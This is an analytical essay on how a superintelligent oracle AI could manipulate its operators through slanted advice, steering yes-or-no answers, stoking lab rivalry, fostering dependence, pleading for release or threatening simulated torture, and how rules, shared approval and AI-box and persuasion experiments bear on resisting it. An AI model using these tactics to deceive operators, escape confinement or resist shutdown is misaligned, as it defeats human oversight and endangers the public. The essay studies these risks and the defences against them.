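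The approval rate therefore can't exceed the starting belief divided by the threshold, which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. A committee that required 90% certainty would approve at most a third of projects, only slightly more than it would under full disclosure. But it would also turn down projects that were 80% likely to be safe. The adviser's advantage also depends on the decision being all or nothing. If the committee gave each project funding in proportion to its chance of being safe, average funding would be the same under every test.

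### What the adviser's commitment does

The model assumes that the adviser is committed to its rule, so the adviser can't change the test or hide the result after seeing it. In the courtroom version, the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention drug trials, whose designers must register their plans in advance.

Now suppose the adviser knows whether each project is safe and can say whatever it likes. It always wants approval, so it would say "safe" every time. The committee would expect this, ignore the report and approve nothing. In this case, the inability to commit hurts the adviser.

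The result changes again if the adviser can't lie but can keep quiet. Suppose it can prove that a safe project is safe. It would do so every time, so a committee that knows this would treat silence as a sign of danger. The committee would then approve only the 30% of projects that are safe, just as under full disclosure. Mattsson and colleagues show that this kind of inference can hurt someone whom an AI is trying to help. In their example, an AI reveals when a defender is strong, which deters an attacker. When the defender is weak, the AI says nothing, and the attacker correctly infers from the silence that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the AI.

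In the battery example, the council learned nothing from the oracle's silence because it couldn't tell whether the oracle was hiding an answer or didn't have one. People can treat an adviser's silence as bad news only if they know the adviser has an answer.

The adviser can benefit even from imperfect commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies official reports that are sometimes replaced by whatever message the interested party prefers. Suppose this happens to the committee's adviser one time in ten, and the committee knows it. The adviser can make up for the lost credibility with a stricter test that passes about 37% of unsafe projects instead of 43%, and still get 60% of projects approved. This works as long as the real test result is reported at least four times in seven. Below that, the committee can't trust any "safe" report enough to approve.

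Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked other forum users whether the model could help people learn from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman doubted it. He replied that developers choose what to reward, so they could heavily penalise an AI for withholding information, and that the harder problem is getting it to tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. He also thought it practically impossible in most cases to list every possible state of the world in advance, as the model requires. Neyman's penalty would work for the committee, where the only question is whether a project is safe, but it is harder to apply to an open question such as the bridge or the tunnel, where every answer has to leave something out. Charlie Steiner pointed out in another reply that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update rationally.

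Steiner's point matters because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no adviser, with or without commitment, can do better than the one in their model if the reader is rational and understands the adviser's strategy. The committee's approval rate is therefore capped at 60% only under those conditions. A committee that took "safe" at face value would approve everything. The operators of a superintelligent oracle would fall between these two cases, since they could suspect it of slanting its answers but would not know its rule for choosing them.

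The model also suggests that a committee can remove much of the adviser's advantage by designing its own test or using evidence from elsewhere, because that advantage comes entirely from designing the test. Requiring the oracle to announce its method in advance would not be enough, because the adviser in the model already does that.

### Steering with yes-or-no answers

If long answers leave so much room for selection, operators might allow only "yes" and "no". *A Proof Against Oracle AI*, a post from 2020 listed on LessWrong, argues that even this would not be safe. The argument has four steps:

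1. The oracle is a superintelligent agent that wants to maximise something, and it answers correctly for as long as it takes to win people's trust.
2. At some point it works out the best procedure for getting what it wants.
3. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of ones and zeros, and a series of yes-or-no answers is also such a string.
4. Over enough questions, the oracle can therefore convey the procedure to people who trust it, and they carry it out without seeing where it leads.

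The argument assumes, without giving a reason, that the oracle's preference extends over many questions. As one commenter put it, the post shows how steering is technically possible but not where the motivation comes from.

The last step is the weakest, because a string of answers means nothing without the questions, and the operators write the questions. For the answers to spell out a program, someone would have to keep asking whether the next binary digit is a one. A one-kilobyte program would take about 8,000 of these questions, and nobody could ask them by accident. A malicious user might ask them on purpose, which is a good reason to control who can use the oracle, but the oracle wouldn't be manipulating that user.

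In a more plausible version, the oracle steers the operators' own decisions through its answers, without the code. Each answer affects what they do and so what they ask next. If each of 20 questions could send a project in either of two directions, there are over a million possible endings. An oracle that could predict the later questions might choose its early answers to reach an ending it liked.

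Even so, the oracle would have far less freedom than if it could choose any of the million endings. If every question has a definite answer and the oracle always tells the truth, it can follow only one path. To leave that path, it has to lie and risk being caught, or wait for questions with no definite answer, such as whether an approach is promising. Operators ask many such questions. But the oracle may not be able to reach any ending it prefers, and people also make decisions for reasons unrelated to its answers.

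An oracle that is reset after each question would find it harder to carry out a long plan, though it might be able to infer from the questions what had happened so far. For example, a question about how best to cool a new computing centre suggests that the user has already decided to build one.

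## How rivalry and weak institutions make operators easier to influence

Unlike the committee in the model of selective advice, real operators have ambitions, rivals and deadlines. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described how people's errors, desire for power and openness to influence reinforce one another. Competition between colleagues, projects and countries makes these weaknesses worse.

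Suppose an engineer at a laboratory forgets to log a conversation with its oracle. The slip would do no harm if she reported it, but she hopes to run the project next year, so she asks the oracle how to tidy up the gap. The oracle can now infer that she has something to hide and something to gain. If it recommends less detailed logs to save storage, the advice suits them both. A colleague who wants the same job gives her more reason to keep quiet. Competition with another laboratory gives her manager a reason not to look closely, and competition with another country may lead the government to excuse both the engineer and her manager.

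*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses more skilfully than any human. Operators will already have rivals and want to know what those rivals are doing, but can seldom check the oracle's answers because competitors keep their work secret. Suppose the oracle reports that another laboratory is two months from a breakthrough, and the operators hurry their own work in response. If no breakthrough comes, they will not know whether the oracle misled them or the other laboratory hit a snag.

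### Why procedures help and why people get round them

Procedures protect operators partly by ensuring that manipulating one person isn't enough. If two operators each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a manipulative answer, requiring both to approve it cuts the risk to 1%. But if both fear the same competitor, their chances may not be independent. An answer that plays on that fear may convince both, and the risk could stay close to 10%. A second approver with no stake in the rivalry therefore protects better than a colleague who shares the fear.

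A rule also lets people decide before they have read anything persuasive. Operators who have agreed never to connect the oracle to a network don't have to reconsider that decision every time the oracle gives them a good reason to connect it.

People notice the daily inconvenience of a safety procedure more than the accidents it prevents. If a second reader adds a day to each answer, the second reading will look like a formality after 500 harmless answers, even though a patient manipulator would also give 500 harmless answers. Senior staff can usually grant exceptions, and they often have the most to gain from finishing first.

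Governments could enforce rules that a laboratory would otherwise drop, if they moved quickly enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### A model of the race

Even people who follow their own rules perfectly may choose weak rules if they are racing against rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability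 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

When every team knows every team's capability, the danger depends on the gap between the best team and the second best:

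leader's safety level = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the second team wins only if it sets its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of success, which is better than the nothing it gets if the leader wins. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2. The second team would then have to give up all precautions just to tie, and its AI would be certain to cause a disaster. Since the second team gains nothing by trying, the leader can stop at 0.2, which leaves an 80% probability of disaster.

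Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas when capability varies between 0 and 2, twice the range of the safety level.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
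| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

As one would expect, having more teams increases the danger here, and lower enmity mostly reduces it. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut its precautions, while a team that doesn't know anyone's capability can only choose a level of precaution that suits the average case.

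These patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The percentages are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts. The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity towards each other and that any information they have is exact, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions. It also assumes that teams reach the equilibrium immediately, although real laboratories would get there, if at all, by cutting precautions one at a time.

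### What an oracle could do to the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Racing to the Precipice* has no adviser, so applying it to an oracle extends their work. Suppose two laboratories are racing to build a more powerful system, and the leader asks its oracle how far ahead it is. The enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80%. If the answer persuades both teams that the lead is only 0.1, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the probability rises to 90%, even though the technology hasn't changed and the oracle hasn't asked for anything. An oracle that wanted more computing power might well prefer a race in which teams build systems before checking that they are safe.

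Operators couldn't protect themselves by assuming that the oracle always makes rivals look closer than they are. If the leader believed its lead was 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.3 and lose to a rival that took no precautions, which would make disaster certain.

An oracle could also influence the race by raising enmity between the sides, using a selection of true facts about what the other side has said and done. With the lead at 0.2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the probability of disaster from 60% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through measures such as building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

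Even an honest oracle could increase the risk of disaster. When two fully hostile teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the probability of disaster is zero (top row of the table). If an oracle truthfully told both teams everyone's capability, that probability would rise to an average of 42% (bottom row). A laboratory that decided not to ask about its competitors still couldn't stop them from asking about it.

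### What developers said about competition in 2026

Some people who build AI describe their situation similarly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed the statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The full text, which the blogger Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, added that this pressure rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk, which is also how a team gets ahead in the model.

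Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the rivalry between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. Axios also reported a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

These statements are good evidence of how people inside the companies see the race, but weaker evidence that they have no choice. Zvi quotes a count that put the signatories at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations, though many were senior. People in a race also have an interest in saying they are forced to hurry. And companies can stop, at least briefly. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its own training after its agents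 escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

That pause followed a break-in that everyone could see. If an oracle steered its owners through ordinary advice, no obvious event would prompt them to pause. They would see only a series of reasonable decisions, each made a little faster than they would have liked.

### Whether it helps to confine one oracle

If developers are racing, even a perfect box is of limited use. Kaj Sotala pointed out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that a cautious group may achieve little by containing its AI if another group later frees one on purpose. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala suggested that some might do this for criminal or terrorist aims, but that economic benefit and competitive pressure could be enough. An owner might even put an AI in charge of a large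 corporation.

Suppose one drug company has a boxed oracle and its chemists spend a week checking each suggestion before they try it, while a rival lets its AI run the laboratory overnight. If the rival keeps finding drugs first, the first company will come under pressure to shorten its checks, then to drop some of them, and eventually to let its own system run the equipment. The rival's unguarded system is therefore dangerous in itself and also weakens the safeguards on the confined one. The oracle could take advantage of this pressure without lying, by accurately reporting that the rival was winning because it no longer waited for its chemists.

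A defender of oracles could reply that confinement can be temporary. A group with the only superintelligent oracle might need just a few months of good answers to learn how to build safe systems, or to help governments agree on limits. This is a real advantage, but it depends on having a lead and not using it up, which is difficult in the race model. The group would also have very little time to check the answers to its most important questions, including what to do about its rivals, so a manipulative oracle could influence it more easily.

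Rivals could instead agree to keep all their systems boxed. Such an agreement needs terms that everyone can sign, and Armstrong observed that groups with opposed values could accept the same description of a safe oracle. The rivals would still need a way to check that nobody was cheating, and "Pacing the Frontier" states that the tools for deliberately pacing development across companies do not yet exist.

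Sotala's objection is therefore sound, but it applies to most precautions that only one developer takes. A laboratory that confines its oracle still removes one source of danger, and it would have little to offer in a wider agreement if it didn't know how to confine one.

### Dependence on a system that people could switch off

The 2012 paper assumed a working off switch, but people may not be willing to use it. The companion paper warned that people might come to depend too heavily on the oracle.

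Such dependence could develop without any single bad decision. Suppose a country's hospitals have used an oracle to set drug doses for ten years. The pharmacists who used to do the work have retired, and nobody has trained replacements. Then an auditor suspects that the oracle's advice on hospital budgets is slanted. Switching it off would certainly harm patients this week, and the slant is only suspected. The minister will probably leave it on and ask for another study, and will be even more reluctant to switch it off if competing neighbouring countries are keeping theirs. The oracle can then influence people more freely, because they have in effect given up their strongest response, which is to switch it off.

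A much milder case occurred in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes what followed. Some users complained about broken routines at work, while others felt they had lost someone. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman said the model would return. He said people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than to earlier technologies. VentureBeat reported that he later promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again.

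*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on the social network X from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model and about 13% expressed dependence on it for work; some expressed both. Posts about having the choice taken away were also linked to demands framed as users' rights, and Lai concluded that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general.

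People grew attached to GPT-4o, and their attachment gave OpenAI a reason to bring it back. Nothing in this episode suggests that GPT-4o planned to stay in service, but users' attachment could make a system harder to switch off whether or not the system intends it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI has named reduced unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

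The restoration lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since Platformer had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million the previous August. Users protested again, and Wu collected 61,846 posts made under the movement's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. This time OpenAI went ahead, although business customers could use the model inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

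Attachment delayed the switch-off but did not prevent it. It helped that OpenAI had newer models to offer. The company said that the August complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it waited to retire the old model until their improved personality and creative abilities were in place. The owner of the only superintelligent oracle would have no such replacement ready. If a competitor also had an oracle, an owner who switched its own off would risk losing users to the competitor. In the posts that Lai collected, one user wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT.

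## Why altruism does not protect the operators

An oracle could exploit its operators' altruism as well as their ambition and rivalry. Armstrong wrote in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that "genuine altruism is no defence". A superintelligent oracle could offer a world free of poverty, hunger, war, disease or death, and the people who care most about others have the most reason to want it. Builders should therefore not rely on choosing the least corruptible operators.

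Altruism protects operators against ordinary bribery, but they can still be manipulated through their beliefs about the oracle, because good intentions do not correct a false belief. An operator who cares only about money might connect the oracle to a network in return for a fortune, even if strangers would bear most of the risk. An altruist would refuse the fortune, but might make the same connection for nothing if she believed it would end malaria.

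### Appeals to an operator's conscience

A promise to help humanity is hard to dismiss because part of it is probably true. A superintelligence could very likely cure diseases that people can't. But the operator doesn't know whether it would do so once it had the power to do something else.

An oracle could also appeal on its own behalf, telling its operators that it is conscious, that confinement hurts it and that switching it off would kill it. The safeguards would support this appeal, because erasing a machine's memory after every question and surrounding it with explosives would be appalling treatment unless the machine feels nothing.

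In 2010, Armstrong published a thought experiment with a stranger appeal. A boxed AI tells an operator that unless she releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of her and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Every copy will remember the last five minutes exactly as she does. The AI then asks how sure she is that she is outside the box. If there were a million copies and she thought she was equally likely to be any of them or the original, she would put her chance of being the original at about one in a million.

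This dilemma exploits concern for others, since an operator who cares about the copies has millions of victims to consider even if she is sure she isn't one of them. But an AI that knows her only through typed messages could hardly reconstruct her mind, and she has no way to check that any copies exist. Also, if she is the kind of person who would immediately switch off any system that made such a threat, an AI that could simulate her accurately would foresee this and gain nothing by threatening her. The AI might try to commit itself first to carrying out its threats whatever she does, and it isn't clear whose commitment would prevail. Still, a system's threat to torture is good evidence that she should not release it.

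### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022, a chatbot's statements about its own rights persuaded Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, to act on its behalf. He worked in the Responsible AI group, which was testing chatbots built on Google's language model LaMDA for hate speech and other toxic behaviour. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes how he came to believe that the model was self-aware. He transcribed nine conversations and submitted an argument that LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. In one transcript, a chatbot called itself a person, discussed its rights and said it feared being turned off. Cabral's *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (2022) reports him saying that over six months LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and believed its rights were.

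Google put Lemoine on paid leave that June for breaching confidentiality. He had spoken to a member of Congress, and Google also complained that he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist. Lemoine said instead that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

Google announced on 22 July that it had dismissed him. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of persistently violating its data security policies. Brian Gabriel, a company spokesman, had earlier said that such systems can talk about anything and, if asked what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur, can produce "text about melting and roaring" (*Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Reached Sentience*). Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whom Google had also fired, agreed with the company on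 this point. She said that these models don't develop intent but reproduce the way people express it in text (Engadget, *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

There is no sign that LaMDA was pursuing anything, and Lemoine didn't give it any power. He became famous because his reaction was unusual, so his case isn't evidence of how common such reactions are. But his job was to test LaMDA, and what seems to have been sincere concern for it led him to go around Google's procedures. The procedures held because other people at Google examined the same claims and disagreed. Their disagreement doesn't settle whether he was right, since Google had a commercial interest in the answer it reached.

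### The altruist's calculation

Consider an operator who must decide whether to grant an oracle some power, such as access to the internet. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the system is benign, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. If refusing counts as zero, she should grant the power when

*p* × G > (1 − *p*) × L, which is the same as *p* > L / (G + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%. Simply counting lives gives about this ratio. Around 62 million people die each year, so a system that prevented every death for 15 years would save about 930 million lives. A hostile system might kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people.

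| Her estimate that the oracle is benign | Expected result of granting power |
|---|---|
| 60% | a loss of 3 times G |
| 85% | a loss of half of G |
| 90% | zero |
| 95% | a gain of half of G |

Suppose a colleague cares about other people only a thousandth as much as she does. His G and L are both a thousand times smaller than hers, so his threshold is also 90%. Her altruism makes her want much more strongly to decide correctly, but it doesn't change which decision looks correct.

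Some kinds of altruism do raise the threshold. If she also cares about future generations, she may think that a disaster would prevent them from living, while a refusal would only delay the benefits. Adding 100 billion future lives to the loss, and none to the gain, raises the threshold to about 99%. But an oracle could reply that a refusal endangers those future people too, perhaps because a competitor is about to release something worse. If she accepts that, the future lives count on both sides and the threshold falls again.

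Much of an operator's evidence about whether the oracle is benign comes from the oracle itself. To raise her confidence that it is benign from 60% to 90%, she needs evidence that is six times as likely to come from a benign oracle as from a hostile one. A hostile oracle that wanted her trust would also supply a working cure for malaria, so the cure is weaker evidence than it may feel. It proves that the oracle can help people, which nobody doubted, but she could easily mistake it for proof that the oracle wants to.

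### What waiting costs

An altruistic operator will also notice that about 170,000 people die each day while she decides. If the oracle is benign and could have prevented all of those deaths, a 30-day safety review leads to about five million avoidable deaths. The oracle could remind her of this every day without saying anything false.

The review is still worth the delay. Suppose the operator is 95% sure that the oracle is benign, which is enough to grant it power if the only alternative is to refuse forever. A review with an even chance of catching a hostile system would save 0.05 × 0.5 × 8.3 billion lives on average, or about 208 million. The delay would lead to 0.95 × 5.1 million deaths on average, or a little under five million. Even if the chance of catching a hostile system were 2%, the review would save more lives than the delay lost.

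An oracle that wanted to avoid the review would do better to argue that the review was pointless. It could say, perhaps correctly, that no human test would expose a superintelligence determined to pass, so people would die during the delay and the review would reveal nothing. But this argument also undermines the operator's confidence, because if no test can tell a hostile oracle from a benign one, it is hard to see how she became 95% sure.

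She should also check what the oracle would use the power for. A confined oracle can write down the formula for a drug and leave people to make it and run the trials, so G should include only the extra benefit of letting the oracle act for itself. If a confined oracle can provide two-thirds of the benefit, the threshold for release rises from 90% to about 96%. Human trials are slow, and a drug might have a flaw that no trial would find, but people can at least stop using it.

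### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

People already argue, without an oracle prompting them, that AI's benefits could justify giving it control. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. According to Mills, Amodei and others think that if an AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping humans in charge would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show they are safer than human drivers.

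Mills pointed to a February interview with The New York Times. In it, Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that there would also be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies objected to ceding control to AI, though they didn't name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said that even offering a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people would "lose all agency and control and voice" in return (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026)).

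Amodei replied on the day the report came out. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he complained Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its story. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the handover of governance "a terrible idea", nearly the same words Altman had used that month. Amodei said he had mixed views on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but that in many cases giving AI more freedom "will save a lot of lives". *Anthropic CEO pushes back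 on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

The two sides' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Both treat the loss of self-government as a harm in itself, which the altruist's calculation left out. Call this harm C. People would suffer it even if the system were perfectly benign, so the threshold becomes

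*p* > L / (G − C + L)

If L is still nine times G, a C half as large as G raises the threshold to about 95%. If C is as large as G, no estimate of *p* is high enough. Altman's remark about cancer implies that he sets C above the value of the cure, and Amodei's sentence about self-determination implies something similar for government.

This protects operators better than altruism does, because no amount of evidence that the oracle is kind reduces C. But it depends on people continuing to value self-government that highly, and the parents of a child with cancer might not. Some people in the industry also seem to expect a handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and said in a lecture that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball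 Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). An oracle could encourage the belief that a handover is inevitable, which would leave people little reason to resist it.

It would also be hard to keep completing tasks separate from governing. A health ministry might let an oracle assign hospital beds, then set the budgets for them, then decide which towns get hospitals. Each of these is a task, and success at one would be a good reason to assign the next. The ministry could hand over most of its work this way without anyone proposing that an AI should govern.

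### Deciding before the oracle makes its case

If operators decide in advance never to grant the oracle power, their decision doesn't depend on *p*, which the oracle can influence. Suppose 60% of oracles are benign, but every oracle, benign or hostile, can persuade its operators to raise *p* above the 90% threshold. Operators who judge each case on its merits will then release them all and lose three times G on average, while operators who follow the rule lose nothing.

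If 95% of oracles were in fact benign, the rule would give up half of G on average, or about 465 million lives by the earlier count. An altruist has to accept that loss knowing that she may be wrong, and she will find this harder than a colleague who cares less. Whoever writes the rule should therefore base it on what people believed before they heard from the oracle, and should not let anyone who talks to it make exceptions.

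Sharing the decision would help if only one operator were persuaded, as Lemoine was when his colleagues were not. It helps less if the operators share the same compassion or the same fear of a competitor. It is therefore better to require approval from people who have never read the oracle's answers and who judge it on other evidence, such as how its developers trained it.

Operators can also treat an unusually persuasive case for crossing a line as a warning. Suppose a hostile oracle would make an overwhelming case for its release 80% of the time and a benign one only 20% of the time. An operator who was 60% sure that her oracle was benign should then drop to 27% on hearing such a case:

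(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. A benign system that could save 170,000 people a day might plead just as hard as a hostile one, and then she could not tell them apart by their pleading. She can make pleading a more reliable warning sign by instructing the oracle never to argue for its own release. A system that does so anyway has disobeyed an instruction, although a benign one might also disobey in a real emergency. If it truthfully warned of an epidemic that only it could stop in time, operators who kept to their rule could check the claim and alert the health authorities, but some people would die because humans were slower.

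If the oracle can suffer, operators who treat every complaint as manipulation would ignore a real victim. But they can treat the system well without releasing it. They could change whatever it complains about while keeping it confined, or save its complete state and pause it until they understand it better. They can undo a pause but probably not a release, so they have good reason to keep the system confined while they are unsure whether it can suffer, but they should keep investigating. They would need evidence beyond what the system says about itself, because a suffering system, a manipulative one and one that merely imitates human writing could all produce the same plea. For the same reason, operators shouldn't be reassured by a system that says it feels nothing.

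## What experiments show about how well people resist persuasion

A rule against releasing an oracle protects the operators only if they still follow the rule after the oracle has argued with them. The 2012 paper's only evidence on this comes from the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game that Eliezer Yudkowsky first played in 2002. More recent experiments, with thousands of participants, measure how far language models can change people's opinions and choices.

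### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought that a sealed computer with a single text channel would contain any AI, because the person at the other end could always refuse to release it. He offered to test this by playing the AI himself against a gatekeeper who had the power to let it out. The two typed to each other in a private channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper if the AI was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean played that July for $20, and both let the AI out.

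Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after the second game, though he says he was already following the AI player's rules before then. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words that release it doesn't count. The gatekeeper may argue badly, refuse to be convinced or step out of character, but has to keep talking and can't ask friends for help. The AI player also decides what happens in the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one that works.

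Under these rules, the AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper merely accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine. The games therefore test whether someone would let the AI out of the box, but not whether it could steer people with its advice while it stayed inside.

Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Counting the two earlier games, he was released in three out of five. People may resist better when they have more to lose, but the two losses could also be bad luck, and the kind of player had changed along with the stakes. The first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine what would persuade them, while the later ones struck Yudkowsky as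 merely curious.

Other people's results are mixed too. A forum user known as Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes writing stricter rules, which required the gatekeeper to read and consider each message, and using them to beat a player called SoundLogic. Tuxedage reports two more losses in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. The overall record given there is three wins and three losses, including games Tuxedage played as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage won one of four games as the AI.

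### What one can infer without transcripts

The players in these games have almost never published what they said. Yudkowsky insisted on secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. That is sensible, since an AI player would presumably have tried something else on a different gatekeeper. But the secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to tell why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have met an argument they couldn't answer, or decided that a good story was worth $10. One reader suspected that players kept their logs private because the arguments would look weak in print. Other forum users did read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that both players had followed the rules.

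The results can't give a release rate either. The gatekeepers were far from a random sample of the public. Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who argued for boxing AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and Tuxedage chose the highest bidders. Even with a random sample, Yudkowsky's three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The record also includes less famous games, with another 26 trials run by Justin Corwin listed on the AI Alignment Forum. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

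The games show that people can be wrong about their own resistance. Someone who can't think of an argument that would persuade them still knows little about what they would do on hearing one. Before playing against Tuxedage, two gatekeepers put their chances of losing at 2% and less than 1%. Both kept the AI in the box, but said afterwards that they had come close to releasing it.

SoundLogic, who did release the AI, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over. The release did no harm in a game, but an operator who connected a real oracle to a network could not undo it by changing their mind a few days later.

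It is hard to say whether the games make release look too easy or too hard. The AI player is only human and has a few hours, while a superintelligent oracle could have years. But the gatekeeper knows that giving in releases no real AI, and so will probably be less careful than someone who believes that lives are at stake.

### Language models against human persuaders

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by using language models. They can randomly assign people to a persuader, test the same model on thousands of people, and publish the results whatever they are.

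In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz and paid them more for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during each question with either a human persuader or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question, and human persuaders earned more when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not be helpful.

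People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. That rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With paid human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%. Most quiz takers still got most questions right, but Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy about twice as much as the humans' did, even though the quiz takers had been warned and had a financial reason to be careful.

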